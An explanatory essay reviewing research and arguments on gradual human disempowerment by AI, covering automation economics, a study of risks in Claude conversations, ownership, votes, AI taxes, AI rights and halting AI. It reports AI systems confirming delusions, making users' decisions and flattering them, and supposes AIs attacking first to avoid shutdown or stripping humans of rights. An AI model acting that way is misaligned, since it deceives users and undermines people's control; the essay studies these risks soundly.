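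| Culture | They create ideas and pass them on | Human art flourishes but has little influence | AI spreads ideas that harm people |

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the resource curse of oil states. They expect the companies and governments that control AI to lose their reasons to invest in everyone else. In their account, a small group of people holds the power. Kulveit and colleagues think even this group could lose control, because an owner who insists on making decisions personally may lose to a rival who leaves them to AI.

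The two accounts imply different remedies. If the danger is a small group of owners, spreading AI and its profits more widely would help a lot, as Drago and Laine recommend. But if competition forces owners to hand decisions to AI, many small owners would face the same pressure as a few large ones.

### Institutions that need people

The first premise has some historical support. Governments and employers have often made concessions to people they needed, but they have also exploited people they needed and sometimes protected people with little economic leverage.

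The premise is weaker for culture. Kulveit and colleagues argue that very harmful ideas and customs tended to disappear along with the communities that adopted them. This protection has never been strong. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China because a community can survive a custom that cripples many of its members. AI could weaken the protection further, since ideas that spread between machines can survive without healthy human communities.

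Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of this kind of spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The behaviour did little harm, but it persisted without anyone setting out to preserve it.

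Whether AI can replace people in the economy depends on the same facts about tasks and costs that will determine wages. In culture, some people will pay extra for a human artist or priest, but Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which readers rated AI poems more highly than human ones. Governments have their own motive to replace officials, because an AI they control will not take bribes, build a personal following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

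### Why firms may automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models one way competition could force firms to use AI. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then has less to spend, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose seven identical firms sell to the same customers. A worker costs $1,000 a week and an AI that does the same job costs $300, so each replacement saves $700. The laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, which leaves them $700 a week poorer. They would have spent half of that $700 on the firms' products, so the seven firms lose $350 in weekly sales, or $50 each.

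Suppose the extra weekly cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to automate to $1,000 for the hardest. A firm acting alone will automate until this cost reaches $650, which is the $700 saving minus its own $50 of lost sales, and so replace 65% of its workers. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $350 of lost sales and stop at 35%.

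The table gives a firm's weekly gain or loss per job it had at the start, compared with a world in which no firm automates.

| | Other six firms automate 35% | Other six firms automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | $61 gain | $29 loss |
| This firm automates 65% | $106 gain | $16 gain |

A firm is $45 better off if it automates 65%, whatever the others do. All seven therefore do so, and each gains $16 instead of the $61 it could have had. Every firm can foresee this, but none can prevent it by holding back.

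Bargaining inside one firm does not solve the problem. If a union persuaded its employer to automate only 35% of its jobs while the other firms went further, the employer would be worse off than if AI had never arrived. Severance pay would help a little: if it cost a firm $200 a week for each job, the firm would automate about 46% of jobs instead of 65%. But workers bargain over their own losses, and six sevenths of the lost sales fall on firms they have no dealings with. An agreement among all seven firms would be unstable, because each could gain by breaking it.

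Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that other firms lose because of it, which is $300 a week in this example. A tax on profits would not change what firms do, because the choice that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it. A universal basic income would support people who lost their jobs but would not change the number of layoffs.

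The result depends on laid-off workers staying poorer. If they moved to better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and firms would automate too little. The main version of the model also assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the clearest sign of the trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs, and that job losses have not yet been large or fast enough to produce it.

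The model supports the premise that competition can force firms to use more AI than they would like. But it assumes that firms still need human customers. If they sold mainly to machines or to the owners of AI, layoffs would barely reduce their sales. In the example, the seven firms would then agree to automate 70% of jobs and would have no reason to regret it.

### Decisions that people already hand over

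People may also hand decisions to AI without any pressure from competitors. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers worked with summaries. One model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks:

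- Claude could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- Claude could make moral judgements for the user, for example by declaring a partner abusive.
- Claude could take over personal decisions or actions, for example by writing every message in a romance.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

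Actual harm is harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The real rates could be higher, since most people who regret following advice probably don't tell the chatbot.

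In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with these risks than to conversations in general. Sharma and colleagues could not explain why the risks became more common, because people who rate conversations may not be typical users and the kind of people who do so may have changed.

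The study covers only one company's chatbot and cannot track people across conversations. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The study also measures something different from the loss of power over institutions, since a man who lets Claude write to his girlfriend still has his job and his vote. Its most useful finding for the wider argument is that people often approve of conversations in which they hand over their judgement, so customer satisfaction is a poor safeguard.

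### Whether losses spread and whether people resist

Companies have often used money to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades lobbying governments and shaping public attitudes. They also warn that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes.

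The tobacco industry is also an example of the opposite process, in which influence spreads from culture to the state and then to the economy in people's favour. Doctors, campaigners and voters eventually turned against the industry, governments taxed and restricted its products, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022.

Jedlička (2026) generalizes this criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios describe the feedback that makes losses worse but leave out the feedback that could slow or reverse them. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, often most strongly when they feel that someone is taking away a freedom. Countries also have different laws and traditions, so AI is unlikely to spread in the same way everywhere.

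Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause enough conflict to change or stop its development. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity, because it could come before the technological one that people fear.

The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, protest and revolution, and expect all three to become less effective. But Jedlička is right that they say little about how people would organise or when they might win, and a smooth decline is only one possible path.

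Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed. One of his examples is the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the industry kept its machines. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. He also does not work out under what conditions each kind of resistance would be decisive.

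The premise that the loss would be permanent has the least evidence behind it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that keep neglecting long-term problems and leave more and more decisions to AI. In the simulation, people lose the ability to recover control after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These figures don't come from the record of any real government, so they deserve little weight as forecasts.

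Kulveit and colleagues suggest a more concrete reason the change might be hard to reverse. People and companies stop investing in skills once they expect AI to replace them. A country that trained no judges for thirty years could not quickly return to human courts, though it could train new judges within a decade or two if nobody prevented it. Whether the loss was permanent would therefore depend on whether people kept some other source of power.

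Several protections do not depend on demand for human work. But somebody has to enforce all of them, and today's enforcers are mostly people whose own work AI might replace.

### Ownership of capital and compute

People who own AI could live on its profits. If the economy grew a hundredfold and a family's share of the world's wealth fell by 90%, the family would still be ten times as rich as before. Its members would not need jobs, and companies would have a reason to make things the family wanted to buy.

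David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed this objection in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He compared human owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but missed out on most of the new wealth. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small share forever, since keeping them alive might cost very little. He expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce.

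The comparison with aristocrats is only partly convincing. An investor today can buy a fund that holds shares in thousands of companies, including new ones. But such a fund cannot include a company that never sells shares to the public, and many people have no investments at all.

Owners can also lose control while keeping their income. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he reads as assuming that people will own all AIs and therefore control them. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their AIs act independently, because those who insist on approving every decision will be too slow. Shareholders who could not understand what their company was doing might be able to dismiss its AI managers only by hiring other AIs.

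A share in a company is worth something only if courts and police make the company honour it, so ownership depends on the state. Owning compute directly gives people a little more leverage, since an owner can refuse to rent out a chip. But one citizen with a 300-millionth of a country's chips would have as little influence as one volunteer on Galaxy Zoo. To have more, owners would have to act together, for example through a public fund they controlled by voting.

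Such a fund would be easier to create early. A government could buy shares for every citizen before share prices rose, and forbid people to sell them, so that nobody would have to give them up in a bad year. If it waited, it would have to pay much more or take the shares from people who had become rich enough to resist.

### Votes and law

Votes count equally whether or not the voter has a job. A majority that owns no AI could still tax it, ban it from certain roles or break up the companies that run it.

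Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws they could not check, and other AI systems would apply those laws. Duvenaud expects many politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find no workable way to do it, because a country that slowed automation would fall behind its rivals. He points out that voters never had a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

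Governments probably have more freedom than this implies. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI in different ways, as Jedlička notes. A country that accepted growth of 4% a year instead of 5% would have an economy about 38% smaller after fifty years, but its people would still be seven times as rich as at the start. The greater danger is that a rival could use its larger economy to build a much stronger army.

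Elections also need people to enforce the result. A president who loses usually leaves office, partly because officials, police officers and soldiers might refuse orders to keep the president in power. AI security forces might obey whoever controlled them. A law that kept people in key army and police positions would therefore protect the vote more directly than a law that protected jobs in general. Parliament would have to pass it before automating those forces, since afterwards there might be no soldiers or police officers left to refuse such orders.

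Duvenaud describes a further threat to political freedom. Governments tolerate protests today partly because most people have jobs and cannot block roads all week. If a third of the population had nothing else to do and had AI to help them organise, protests could become so disruptive that a government might restrict protest in order to survive. The government would also have less reason to let people move around freely if it did not need them to go to work.

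### Taxes on AI

Taxes on AI could pay people an income and keep public services running after wages fell, but governments would have to collect them from companies that can move profits abroad. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text by which many AI companies already measure AI use and charge for it.

AI companies might report too few tokens, so the cloud companies that run their models would check. They would first try to verify the number without looking inside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount based on average use, and if that also failed, they would inspect the model itself. The tax would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive money. Irwin and colleagues have not yet solved the problem of people who run models on their own computers.

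Mowshowitz asks how a government could tax income from AI separately once most people worked under AI direction. A token tax partly avoids this difficulty, because the tax office can measure how much AI people use without having to work out who earned the money.

Governments will want tax revenue whether or not they need workers, so they have their own reason to enforce the tax, but they have less reason to pass the money on. In Duvenaud's view, people who lived on payments from a fixed budget would be like baby birds competing for food, since each group could get more only if another got less. A government that decided how much each group received would have great power over how people lived. If the constitution required an equal payment to everyone, the government would have less room to reward its supporters.

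Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. An early start would also let millions of people get used to the payments and defend them at elections. A later government could still repeal an ordinary law, so the tax, like ownership, depends on the vote.

### Legal rights for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes protecting people by giving AIs with their own goals the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Without these rights, an AI that expected people to shut it down would have a reason to attack first, and people who expected an attack would have a reason to shut it down. With them, AIs and people could make a series of small trades, which would give both sides something to lose from a fight.

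The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should worry less about whether machines share human values and more about whether they obey the law. Machines would need property rights and courts to deal peacefully with one another, so robbing people would put at risk the laws they themselves relied on.

An unusual strength of Hanson's proposal is that the AIs would enforce the law for their own benefit, so the protection would not depend on human work or human police. But a legal system can strip one group of its rights and still protect everyone else. In 1942 the US government began to intern about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, many of whom lost homes and businesses, while other Americans could still rely on their contracts. AIs could similarly strip humans of their rights and keep enforcing the law among themselves.

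Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends more on trade, so it would protect people less as AIs stopped needing them. Property rights would also let AIs bid against people for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues instead suggest restricting the assets AIs may own.

Early contracts would be most likely to work, because people would still have something to sell and could still punish an AI that broke them. But rights for AIs would be hard to withdraw if the plan went wrong, so a cautious government could begin with limited rights, such as letting an AI earn money but not buy land.

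### AI that represents people

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates to represent people. A delegate could read every contract and proposed law, explain what mattered to its client and negotiate as fast as the AI on the other side. People who cannot afford a lawyer today would gain most.

Even an excellent negotiator can do little for a worker whose employer is happy to lose her, because she has little to bargain with. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas considered a proposal to give every worker an AI agent and concluded that it would not end the layoff trap, because each firm would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back on layoffs even if negotiation cost nothing.

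Delegates could be more useful for organising. CAPTCHA solvers and Mechanical Turk workers were spread across many countries and competed with one another. If each worker had had a delegate, the delegates could have found one another, agreed on a minimum price and noticed when somebody undercut it. This would work only while customers still needed the workers, which is a good reason to start organising early.

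People would also need to know that their delegate was loyal. The company that trained it might make it favour the company's interests, and rich clients could pay for better delegates. Delegates trained to please their clients could flatter them, since users in Sharma and colleagues' study often approved of conversations that put their judgement at risk. Lawyers have a legal duty to act for their clients, and governments could impose a similar duty on companies that provide delegates. Courts and independent testers would have to enforce it, preferably starting while people could still judge the delegates' work themselves.

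### The ability to halt AI or impose costs

People who contribute nothing could still have leverage if they could switch AI off. Data centres are large buildings that need electricity, cooling and new chips, and governments know where most of them are. A credible threat to close them could help enforce the other protections.

The threat becomes less credible as society comes to rely on AI. If AI ran hospitals, food deliveries and the power grid, a shutdown could hurt ordinary people more than the owners, who could afford private supplies. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest before it becomes serious. Sabotage and riots would then become harder, leaving the remaining power to halt AI with the officials who controlled the off switch.

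Those officials would need strong reasons to use it. Companies would lose money every hour of a halt, and the country would give an advantage to any rival that kept its AI running. Mowshowitz argues that countries would find it much harder to agree to stop using AI than to pause its development, because far more companies and people use AI than develop it. An agreement on halting AI would therefore be easiest to reach while only a few companies can build the most capable systems and most essential services can still run without them.
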